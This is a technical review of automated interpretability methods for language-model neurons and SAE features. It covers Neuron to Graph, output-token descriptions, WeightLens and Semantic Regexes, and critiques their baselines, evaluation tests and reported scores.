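The program first prunes each passage. It finds the token with the highest activation, called the pivot, and deletes everything else. It then puts back the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation on the pivot reaches half its original value.

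Next, the program measures how much each remaining token matters to the pivot. It replaces the token with a meaningless padding token and computes

$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{masked}}}{a}$$

where $a$ is the activation on the pivot in the pruned passage and $a_{\text{masked}}$ is the activation after the replacement. A value near 1 means that the neuron hardly responds without that token. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, an earlier version of the work, give the formula in this form and set the threshold for an important token at 0.75. The longer paper prints the fraction upside down, which matters to anyone who codes the method from the text.

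Ten passages cover only some of the contexts that activate a neuron, so the program generates more. DistilBERT, the small fill-in-the-blank model, proposes substitutes for each important context token, while the pivot stays the same. The program runs the subject model on each new version of the passage and keeps the version if the pivot's activation stays above half of its value in the pruned passage.

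Finally, the program stores the sequences in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. It enters each sequence backwards from the pivot and replaces unimportant context tokens with wildcards that match any single token. At the end of each path, it records the activation as a share of the neuron's highest known activation.

To predict activations on new text, the program checks whether each token is a stored pivot. If it is, the program steps backwards through the text for as long as the tokens match a branch. It returns the activation recorded at the end of the matching path, the highest such activation if several paths match, or 0 if none do.

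One of the paper's examples is a neuron in layer 1 that fires on "everyone" when "except" comes before it. (In the figure's caption, the neuron fires on "except" instead, but the steps are the same.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron's highest known activation is 10 and that it reaches 9 on "everyone" in the passage "pleased nobody except everyone". On "everyone" alone the activation is 2, which is too low, so the program puts back "except". The activation rises to 8 and pruning stops. Replacing "except" with padding lowers the activation to 1, so the importance of "except" is 1 − 1/8 = 0.88. DistilBERT predicts "but" and "with" as substitutes for "except". The program keeps "but everyone", which gives 6, and discards "with everyone", which gives 2. The finished graph has one pivot, "everyone", and two paths, through "except" (8/10 = 0.8) and "but" (6/10 = 0.6).

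### Two tables as reference points

Foote and colleagues compared the graphs with two lookup tables built from the same ten passages. The token table stores the highest activation seen for each token, whereas OpenAI's table stored the average. The n-gram table stores an activation for each token together with the five tokens before it, and predicts 0 unless all six match.

This is what the three would predict for the invented neuron on new text:

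| New text | Neuron | Graph | Token table | 5-gram table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "except everyone" in a new sentence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "hello everyone" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "except anybody" | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The token table predicts a firing wherever it sees a token that has fired before. The graph's pivots are also tokens that activated the neuron in those passages, and DistilBERT never adds new ones. Almost every firing that the graph predicts is therefore one that the table predicts too, which makes the table's recall close to an upper limit for the graph's. (A rare exception is a token that activated the neuron weakly in the original passage but strongly in a shortened or altered version.)

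The 5-gram table is a looser guide to the best possible precision. When the last six tokens match a sequence seen before, the neuron usually responds as it did then, so the table's predictions are mostly right. A graph could still be more precise, because it can require context from more than five tokens back.

For the test, Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half of its highest known value. They computed F1 for each neuron and averaged the scores over the layer. Building all 18,432 graphs took about 48 hours, or roughly nine seconds per neuron, on a single T4, a modest graphics processor.

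| Layer | F1: graph | F1: token table | F1: 5-gram table | Precision: graph | Precision: token table | Precision: 5-gram table | Recall: graph | Recall: token table | Recall: 5-gram table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
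| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.26 |

The graph has the highest F1 in every layer. Compared with the token table, its recall is 5 to 13 points lower and its precision is 17 to 28 points higher. Its F1 lead over the better of the two tables is largest in layer 1, at 0.21, and shrinks to 0.09 in layer 5.

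All three methods can predict firings only on tokens from the ten passages, so the token table misses 11% of firings in layer 0 and 19% in layer 5. The graph misses 32% in layer 5, and more than half of those misses are on tokens it could not have learned from the ten passages. Its larger problem in deep layers is low precision. More than 60% of the firings it predicts in layer 5 are wrong, because the neuron depends on context that the graph leaves out.

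### What the test leaves open

Both tables are extreme cases, since one ignores context and the other requires an exact match of five tokens. The graph is supposed to find the right amount of context for each neuron. A stronger baseline would be a table with one or two tokens of context, or one that tries the longest context first and falls back to shorter ones. Without such a baseline, we can't tell how much of the graph's lead comes from measuring importance and how much from using a moderate amount of context.

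The graph was also built from more evidence than the tables. All three started from the same ten passages, but the graph-building program then ran the subject model on shortened, masked and altered versions of them, and the tables did not use those results. Foote and colleagues argue that the falling recall in deep layers shows the value of DistilBERT's substitutions, but they do not report a graph built without the substitutions or a table built with them.

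Another weakness is that the evaluation text consists only of passages that activate the neuron very strongly, a limit acknowledged in the earlier version of the paper. Neuron to Graph reports scores only for firing tokens. This is reasonable because precision still counts false alarms on silent tokens, and the many correct predictions of silence don't swamp the result. In the earlier version, which scored silent tokens separately, F1 on those was 1.0 in every layer, while F1 on firing tokens fell from 0.74 to 0.42.

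The missing ordinary text matters more, because false alarms reduce precision more when firings are rare. Suppose a hypothetical neuron fires 20 times in its ten test passages, which contain 10,240 tokens. A graph with the average precision and recall for layer 0 would catch about 17 of these firings and raise about 8 false alarms. If the neuron fired only once in 10,240 tokens of ordinary text, and the rate of false alarms stayed the same, precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.09. The rate might be lower in ordinary text, which contains fewer near misses, but the published test can't show how much lower.

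The two halves of the evidence may also be less separate than they look. In layer 5 the 5-gram table caught 26% of firings, about twice its share in layer 0. Foote and colleagues suggest this is because deeper neurons need longer and more specific context. But the table can succeed only where the same six tokens occur in both halves, and needing more context doesn't make a sequence recur. A more likely reason is that the top passages for deep neurons include text that repeats almost word for word. One published graph describes a layer 3 neuron that responds to software licences, which are this kind of text. A stricter test would remove near-duplicates before splitting the passages.

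Some neurons also have patterns that a graph cannot express. Foote and colleagues searched the finished graphs and found a neuron that fires on seemingly unrelated tokens when they are part of a repeated sequence, such as "ab…ab". A person can describe this pattern in a few words, but a trie can only list tokens from the examples used to build it, so it fails to predict activation when a new sequence repeats. The method works much better for neurons that respond to fixed syntax, and the paper shows compact graphs for import statements in Go and Python.

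Neuron to Graph also misses exceptions. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied SAE features of the attention layers in GPT-2 Small and found one that responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" appears earlier in the text. Activating passages don't show what suppresses a feature. Even if they did, the trie couldn't use that information, because it returns the highest value among the matching paths, so an extra path cannot lower the prediction. The earlier version of Neuron to Graph returned the value from the longest matching path, which would at least let a specific case override a general one.

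The phrase "without a large language model" also needs qualifying, because DistilBERT is a small language model and influences which contexts the graph covers. The program checks every substitute against the neuron itself, so DistilBERT can cause omissions but can't insert a false path. GPT-4, by contrast, can write a sentence that is wrong about the neuron.

### A fair test of a table, a graph and a sentence

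Foote and colleagues did not score GPT-4's explanations on the neurons they studied. They mention OpenAI's work and argue that sentences are harder for a program to search and compare. That is true, but it doesn't show which explanations are more accurate.

Published F1 scores don't provide a fair comparison between the graphs and GPT-4's explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports an F1 of 0.56 for GPT-4's sentences, which falls between the graphs' 0.68 in layer 0 and 0.37 in layer 5. But it used a different model, choice of neurons, firing threshold and kind of test text. Each of these differences could change F1 by more than the gap between the methods.

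A direct comparison would start with a random sample of neurons from every layer of one model. Selecting neurons by one method's scores would favour that method, as Lee and colleagues found with prompts.

All three explanations would then need the same evidence. In the published studies, the graph was built from ten passages of 1,024 tokens, while GPT-4 was given five of 64. That is 32 times as much text for the graph, not counting its experiments on the subject model. The simplest remedy is to give the table and GPT-4 the altered passages and their activations too. This would also test whether GPT-4 writes better explanations when it is shown which changes silence the neuron.

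The test text should mix strong activations, weaker ones and ordinary passages, with duplicates removed. The ordinary passages take the most compute, because a scorer would have to process about 500,000 tokens to find 50 firings of a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000. Searching that much text takes little compute with a trie but a lot with a language model. One solution is to collect passages on which at least one of the explanations predicts a firing, add a random sample of the rest, and weight the results so that they represent the full corpus. For the sentence explanation, a model that uses less compute could do the first search, and the scorer would then process only the passages that model found.

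Each explanation should also use the predictor that suits it: a lookup for the table, backward matching for the graph, and a language model for the sentence. The predictors' outputs have different scales, since a simulator predicts values from 0 to 10 while a graph predicts a share of the maximum. A fixed threshold of one half could therefore favour one by accident. Researchers could set each threshold on separate text, or report correlation as well as F1.

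This comparison may be uneven, because a sentence's score also depends on its scorer. Given the explanation "names of mathematicians", a good scorer will recognise names that were not in the evidence, which no table or trie can do. That is a real advantage of language, and a fair test should keep it. But a scorer can also predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

The risk that a model will guess well without using the explanation is clearest outside neuron research. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of how the classifiers worked. They balanced the test items between the classifier's right and wrong answers, so that a model that solved the task correctly would score 0.5. On several datasets, models given only the task description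 and class names scored above 0.7, and explanations usually added little. Three of the four models did slightly better with explanations, while Llama 3.1 8B did worse. A neuron scorer has no class names to work from, so it probably has less room to guess, but the same controls would be worth running.

We can separate the explanation from its reader by adding conditions in which the language model also reads the table and the graph, printed as text:

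| Explanation | Predictor | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | Lookup | How far single tokens go |
| Graph | Backward matching | The gain from context, compared with the table |
| Sentence | Language model | The sentence and its reader as one system |
| Table or graph, printed as text | The same language model | The form of explanation, with the reader held fixed |
| None | The same language model | What the reader can guess |

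To find which system predicts a neuron's activations best, a comparison should test the sentence with its scorer and the graph with its trie. The same reader should use all the explanations if the aim is instead to find which is most informative. The results could differ, because a graph might predict better than a sentence when used with its own trie, but worse when a language model has to read it as a long list of tokens.

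The graph has a version of the reader problem too, because the score is for the trie, while people see a simplified picture of it. The program draws this picture by removing the wildcards and merging identical tokens at the same depth. One of the paper's examples is a neuron in layer 4 that activates only if "idae", the ending of many animal family names, appears somewhere earlier in the text. In the picture, "idae" can seem to count at any distance, but the trie accepts it only at recorded distances. Merging can also suggest combinations that the trie does not contain. A high score for the trie therefore does not guarantee that a person reading the picture would predict the neuron equally well.

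No study published by December 2026 appears to have made this comparison. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) came close by putting both kinds of explanation on one website, but no neuron had both, because the graphs covered only the six-layer SoLU model and GPT-4's sentences covered only two GPT-2 models. Friedman and colleagues evaluated their rules in much the same way as Neuron to Graph, but in their main results they did not compare the rules with sentences. They also used equal numbers of activating and silent examples, so a rule that always predicts firing would have an F1 of 0.67. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compares graphs of SAE features with simple token counts, but for grouping features rather than predicting them. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a structured language for its explanations, but a language model still writes them.

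### Graphs as a cheap grader of SAE features

The method was later used mainly to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2024, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used an improved version of Neuron to Graph to test whether larger SAEs have features that are easier to explain. The test required a measure of precision, and measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive. The paper described Neuron to Graph as much less expressive than English but far cheaper.

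Their version finds the shortest ending of a passage that still activates the feature at half strength, then replaces each token with padding to see which can become wildcards. It also adds padding at the start to check whether the feature depends on position in the text. The team built each graph from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and measured recall on another 16. This is a harder test than the original because random activations include weak and untypical ones. Results varied widely between features. One graph had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

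On GPT-2 Small, SAEs were generally easier to explain with graphs when they had more features and when fewer features were active at once. Gao and colleagues also found that SAEs that enforce sparsity by keeping only the *k* largest activations had more than 1.5 times the recall of standard SAEs, with slightly lower precision.

They then used the graphs to replace the features themselves, much as OpenAI had done with simulated neurons in 2023. For each feature they multiplied the graph's prediction *s* by a constant chosen to bring it as close as possible to the true activation *a*:

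$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

This value of *c* minimises the average squared error $\mathbb{E}[(a - cs)^2]$. They rebuilt the model's internal state from these predictions and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted the next token. The graphs accounted for more of GPT-2's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens did, and larger, sparser SAEs did better. This test improves on F1 because it weights each false alarm and missed firing by how much it harms GPT-2's predictions.

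These results also show that the method works outside SoLU models. The algorithm needs only one activation per token, although the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes Neuron to Graph as limited to SoLU models. Foote and colleagues had said that it applies to other models, though they expected less complete graphs where neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Grading features by their graphs favours those that follow simple token patterns. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more features to be active at once made the graphs worse but improved two other measures, which were how well single features matched known concepts and how narrowly each feature affected the output. Earlier layers were easier to explain by token patterns, while later layers did better on the other two measures. Someone who chose an SAE by its graph score alone would therefore pick a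 different one from someone who used the other two measures. The team also warned that the method captures only very simple patterns.

They also noted that features which fire very often are easy to explain by this measure, whatever they respond to. If a feature is active on a share *d* of the test items, an explanation that always predicts firing has a precision of *d* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2d/(1+d)$. This is almost zero for a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, but 0.67 for one that fires on half of all tokens.

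Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained SAEs whose features describe whole steps in a model's reasoning instead of single tokens. They used Neuron to Graph to compare three limits on how much the features could activate. On a set of school maths problems, F1 was 0.53 with the tightest limit, 0.61 with the middle one and 0.79 with the loosest. They conclude that a tight limit forces unrelated ideas into the same feature. But a looser limit may also let features fire more often, which raises F1 by itself. In one of their SAEs, an average of 29% of features were active at each step. For a feature that fires on 29% of steps, always predicting that it fires would give an F1 of 0.45. Computing this baseline for each limit would show how much of the increase could be due to more frequent firing.

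Yang and colleagues then gave the patterns to Gemini-3-Pro, a large language model from Google, which summarized each in a label of three to six words. The F1 scores measure the graphs, not the accuracy of the labels.

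## One part changed at a time: output tokens, weights and semantic regexes

Neuron to Graph differs from GPT-4's explanations in several ways. A gap between two methods' scores is easier to interpret when researchers change only one part of the pipeline. Three studies from 2025 come close to this design. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, replaced the explainer's usual input, text that activates the feature, with tokens from the model's output. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, in *Circuit Insights*, read descriptions from a model's weights, without an explainer or a corpus. *Semantic Regexes* kept the corpus and the explainer but replaced English with a small formal language.

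### Output tokens as evidence

A language model's last step multiplies its internal vector by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine which token the model is likely to produce next. A feature is a direction in the same space, so we can multiply it by the same matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this VocabProj:

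$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here $v_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and *w* has one entry per token. The researchers keep the 50 tokens with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. VocabProj can be computed without any text and without running the model, but it doesn't account for what later layers do to the vector. This may be why it describes the output of early-layer features less well.

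Their other method, TokenChange, includes the later layers. It runs the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, holds the feature's activation at a high value, and records how much each token's logit changes on average. The researchers rank the tokens by this change and keep 20 from each end.

A language model still writes the description. GPT-4o mini is given either list and told to write a sentence about what the tokens have in common, ignoring noise such as programming jargon. The baseline, MaxAct, gives the same model the five passages that activate the feature most, as in the 2023 method. The researchers took most MaxAct descriptions from Neuronpedia and regenerated 1,080 of them as a check, finding similar scores.

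The two kinds of evidence can lead to different descriptions that are both correct. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the work, gives the example of a feature in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. The feature activates on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes "week", "day" and "year". MaxAct produces a description about political events, while VocabProj produces one about units of time. The feature seems to help the model write phrases such as "election year".

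Output-token methods are also supposed to save computing. For all the neurons in Gemma-2 2B, the researchers estimate 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations for MaxAct, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ for TokenChange. The TokenChange figure looks far too low. By the paper's rule of six operations per parameter per token, one TokenChange run over 1,024 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations, and each neuron needs its own run. The estimate covers only about eight runs, but the model has more than 200,000 neurons. VocabProj takes less computing than MaxAct however many neurons we describe, but TokenChange does so only for fewer than about 3,000, because MaxAct records every neuron in one pass over the corpus.

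### Two tests that rank the methods differently

The input-based test measures whether a description identifies what activates the feature. Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers run the sentences through the subject model and take the feature's highest activation in each. The description passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the other five.

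The output-based test checks whether the description identifies what the feature does. The researchers give the model openings such as "I think" and let it continue while they hold the feature at four different strengths. They do the same with two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

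The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. Some SAEs read the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, and others read the output of a feed-forward layer. "Joint prompt" means the explainer saw the evidence from all three methods at once, and "joined descriptions" means the researchers placed the three finished descriptions one after another.

| Method | Gemma, residual SAE: input | Output | Gemma, feed-forward SAE: input | Output | Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE: input | Output | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons: input | Output |
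|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three, joint prompt | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three, joined descriptions | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

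For Gemma's residual features, MaxAct beats VocabProj by 6.5 points on inputs but trails it by 7.3 points on outputs. The paper reports this reversal for every model and type of feature, but its numbers include exceptions. For Llama's residual features, MaxAct is 7.6 points ahead of VocabProj on outputs and level with TokenChange. For GPT-2 Small's residual features, MaxAct is slightly ahead of both on outputs, though within the margin of error.

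Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that output tokens can often replace activating text even for describing inputs. The evidence comes mostly from Gemma's residual features, where an explainer with both token lists scored only 3.5 points below MaxAct. For Gemma's feed-forward features, the gap was 26 points. On GPT-2 Small's feed-forward features, VocabProj passed the input test 6.3% of the time, compared with 39.7% for MaxAct.

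The input test is easy to pass with a partly correct description. Suppose that each of the five activating sentences has a 20% chance of triggering the feature, and that the neutral sentences never do. One activation is enough, so the description passes with a probability of $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$. The neutral sentences are also supposed to be completely unrelated to the description, so the test doesn't include sentences that nearly match it.

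Its floor also depends on the type of unit. An SAE feature often has zero activation on all ten sentences. Both averages are then zero and the description fails, so an uninformative description should pass much less than half the time. Llama's neurons have non-zero activations on nearly every token, so one average will almost always be higher than the other, and an uninformative description should pass about half the time. The high input scores for neurons in the table therefore do not show that neurons are easier to describe than SAE features. Scoring shuffled explanations would measure the floor for each type, but the study did not do this.

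### What a combined description gains

Giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence raised the input score for Gemma's residual features from 56.6 to 66.6, and the output score from 49.2 to 64.9. We would expect adding output tokens to raise the output score. The higher input score is more surprising, because MaxAct already used the activating passages.

The output tokens might help the explainer recognise what the passages have in common, but the prompt changed too. The joint prompt asks for one or two sentences describing both what triggers the feature and what it does, so the descriptions are longer and give Gemini more words to use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions have an advantage on this test, since one activating token in a sentence is enough. They could have separated the effect of the tokens from that of the prompt by keeping the joint prompt and inserting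 output tokens from a different feature. If the input score still rose, the prompt would be the cause.

The joined descriptions include the MaxAct description word for word, yet on Gemma's feed-forward features they scored 31.6 on the input test, compared with 50.4 for MaxAct alone. So the drop must come from how Gemini used the additional text, probably by writing sentences about the feature's outputs. The joint prompt, which draws on the same three kinds of evidence, scored 55.7. Changing how the evidence was combined therefore made a difference of 24 points, while adding output tokens to MaxAct in the joint prompt gained only 5.

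For Llama's neurons, the researchers also tested descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which had an extra advantage because they were chosen from many candidates for their simulation scores. These descriptions scored 89.8 on inputs, higher than any combination, and 39.0 on outputs. Selecting descriptions by how well they predict activations improved the input score by 4 points over MaxAct, but the output score by only 2, which is within the margin of error.

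Human ratings mostly agree with the automatic tests. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They preferred MaxAct to VocabProj on inputs, VocabProj to MaxAct on outputs, and the joint prompt on both. MaxAct may have had an advantage on inputs, because the raters judged its descriptions against the same data used to write them.

The researchers also used output tokens to find text that activates "dead" features, which had never fired on Neuronpedia's corpus. For each of 1,850 such features, they built 1,600 prompts, some from the descriptions and most from random combinations of the tokens. At least one prompt activated 62% of the residual features and 9.1% of the feed-forward ones. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was just one token after the marker that opens a text. Many of the features are therefore not really dead, but it is unclear how much the output tokens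 helped, because the researchers did not test the same number of prompts built from tokens chosen at random from the whole vocabulary.

### Descriptions read from weights

WeightLens, the first of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, removes the explainer as well as the corpus. It works on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output vector from its input vector. Each feature has an encoder vector $f_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector $f_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

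This structure makes it possible to measure how strongly one feature drives another. On token *t*, feature *i′* in layer *l′* contributes the following amount to feature *i* in a later layer *l*:

$$a^{(l',i')}_t \left( f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(l',i')} \cdot f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(l,i)} \right)$$

The activation $a^{(l',i')}_t$ depends on the text, but the product in brackets depends only on the weights, so we can calculate it without running the model.

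WeightLens goes through the layers in order and describes each feature using tokens. It first multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings and keeps the tokens with unusually high values (for Gemma-2-2B, at least 4.5 standard deviations above the mean). Next, it finds features in earlier layers with an unusually strong connection to this one and adds the tokens from their descriptions to the candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate token alone and drops those that do not activate the feature. Finally, a standard language tool merges different forms of a word, such as "prepare" and "preparing".

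Golimblevskaia and colleagues give the example of a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that activates on "all". Its strongest tokens in the first step are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated and fail the final check. But the feature has a very strong connection to one in layer 18 that responds directly to "all", "All" and "ALL", and in the second step the layer 20 feature inherits these tokens. Projecting each feature onto the vocabulary separately would have found only noise here.

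The finished description is a list of words that no language model has edited. The researchers also tested two variants. One adds the tokens the feature promotes, found by the same projection as in VocabProj, and the other uses GPT-4o-mini to turn the lists into a sentence. The method still depends on text indirectly, because the transcoder was trained on it.

### Which features WeightLens can describe

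The researchers compared WeightLens with Neuronpedia's descriptions and with MaxAct*, which shows an explainer 15 passages drawn from the 1,000 that activate a feature most. Language models graded the descriptions in four tests. Clarity is high if text that a model writes from the description activates the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness is high if the feature activates more on natural passages that fit the description than on random ones. Purity measures whether the passages that activate the feature fit the description, so it falls when the description leaves out some of what the feature responds to. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the described concept more or less common in the model's output.

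These are averages over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2B in the published results, with about 250 features per layer:

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with output tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with output tokens, phrased by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
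| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The paper claims that WeightLens matches or exceeds these baselines on token-based features, which respond to particular words whatever the context. This holds for clarity, where WeightLens beats both baselines in all ten layers, and for responsiveness on average, but not for purity, where it is below both in all ten layers. The faithfulness scores are too low to separate the methods. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect on the output.

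WeightLens descriptions are therefore usually correct but incomplete. One feature in layer 3 responds to "receptor" and also to Python code that draws plots. WeightLens found the connection to "plots" and "plotted" in the weights, but neither word alone activated the feature, so the final check removed them. The remaining description, "receptor", scores well on clarity because text containing the word does activate the feature, but badly on purity because it misses the code.

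The final check also gives WeightLens an advantage over the baselines on clarity. Every word in its list has already activated the feature in a run of the model, and the clarity test measures whether text written from that list activates the feature. A fairer baseline would take the words that most strongly activate the feature in a corpus, as a token lookup table does, and run the same check on them. We could then tell whether the weights identify the right words better than the corpus does, or whether a checked list of words does better on this test than a sentence.

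The selection of features matters even more. WeightLens counts a feature as token-based if at least one candidate token passes the check, and it doesn't describe the others. It described 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison appears to cover only the described features, which are easier for every method. In layer 12 of Gemma, MaxAct* had an average clarity of 0.33 on the features in this comparison but 0.17 on those the researchers used to test their other method.

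Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that activation-based descriptions also do poorly where WeightLens fails, but a poor description can still be better than none. If we give missing descriptions a clarity of 0, WeightLens averages about 0.327 × 0.63 = 0.21 over all of Gemma's features. The features that WeightLens can describe contribute 0.327 × 0.50 = 0.16 to MaxAct*'s average, so MaxAct* would overtake WeightLens if it averaged 0.07 on the rest. MaxAct* probably averages more than 0.07 on those features even in layer 12, which has few token-based features.

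CircuitLens, the other method in the paper, is meant for features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions. It then hides the irrelevant words, groups the passages by which parts of the model caused the activation, and has a language model describe each group and merge the descriptions. CircuitLens still needs a corpus and an explainer.

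With passages from the same large corpus as MaxAct*, the full version of CircuitLens had an average clarity of 0.62, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct*, and the two had similar purity. Its clarity fell to 0.43 when the corpus was about a hundred times smaller and the passages came from the whole range of activations instead of the top. The choice of passages made as much difference as the method, so the comparison on the same corpus is more informative. That comparison still doesn't show which part of CircuitLens produced the gain, because the hidden words, the grouping and the prompts all differ from the baseline.

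### Explanations in a formal language

*Semantic Regexes* addresses a problem that Huang and colleagues had raised in 2023, that English descriptions are often vague. The explainer has to write in a language with three basic elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches a word in all its forms, and a *field* matches anything in a category. The explainer can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, mark an element as optional, or restrict a pattern to a context. For example:

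`@{:context politics:}([:field color:])`

This describes a feature that activates on names of colours in political text. It matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies". An English description such as "colours in politics" is just as short, but leaves it unclear whether the word "colour" itself counts. With *symbol* in place of *field*, the pattern would match only the word "colour".

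The name comes from regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. But no simple program can apply a semantic regex, because doing so can require judging whether a passage is political or what counts as a colour. In this respect, the language is closer to English than to the graphs in Neuron to Graph.

The researchers compared semantic regexes with two English prompts, the 2023 prompt and a later one called max-acts, which marks the activating words within normal text. GPT-4o-mini was both explainer and scorer throughout. The researchers state that the methods differ only in the language available to the explainer, but their list of settings shows other differences. The table lists these settings and the average scores over three sets of SAE features, one from GPT-2 Small and two from Gemma-2-2B.

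| | 2023 prompt | max-acts | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples shown | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Maximum tokens per example | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Activation needed to mark a token | all values listed | 60% of maximum | 30% of maximum |
| Sample answers in the prompt | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Temperature (randomness of the explainer) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
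| Fuzzing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The paper concludes that semantic regexes are as accurate as English, although max-acts is ahead in 17 of the 18 comparisons (six tests on each of three sets of features). It bases this conclusion on a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss of more than 5%. It reports that semantic regexes passed in five of the 18 comparisons: clarity for all three sets, detection for GPT-2 and responsiveness for one Gemma set. These results support a claim of equal clarity, but not of equal accuracy in general. On purity, semantic regexes scored below both English prompts, so they seem to leave out more of what activates a feature.

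The two English prompts also differ by 0.23 in clarity, far more than max-acts differs from semantic regexes, so settings other than the language can change these scores a lot. It's hard to say which method those settings favour here. Max-acts showed the explainer twice as many examples as the semantic regex prompt did, but the researchers chose the 30% threshold because it suited semantic regexes, and they let the explainer write a short explanation before giving its final answer. The fuzzing test also marked tokens at a different threshold for each method, so the two fuzzing scores come from different test items.

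The researchers repeated the comparison on 520 GPT-2 features with GPT-4o, a stronger model, as explainer and scorer. They report that the relative results stayed the same, but the 2023 prompt improved much more than semantic regexes did. With GPT-4o-mini it scored below semantic regexes on four of the five tests they repeated. With GPT-4o it scored above them on four of the five:

| Test | 2023 prompt, GPT-4o-mini | Semantic regex, GPT-4o-mini | 2023 prompt, GPT-4o | Semantic regex, GPT-4o |
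|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Responsiveness | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Purity | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Several of these gaps are tiny, but the changes in responsiveness and purity are larger. These larger changes fit the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that the 2023 prompt is a poor baseline when the explainer is weak.

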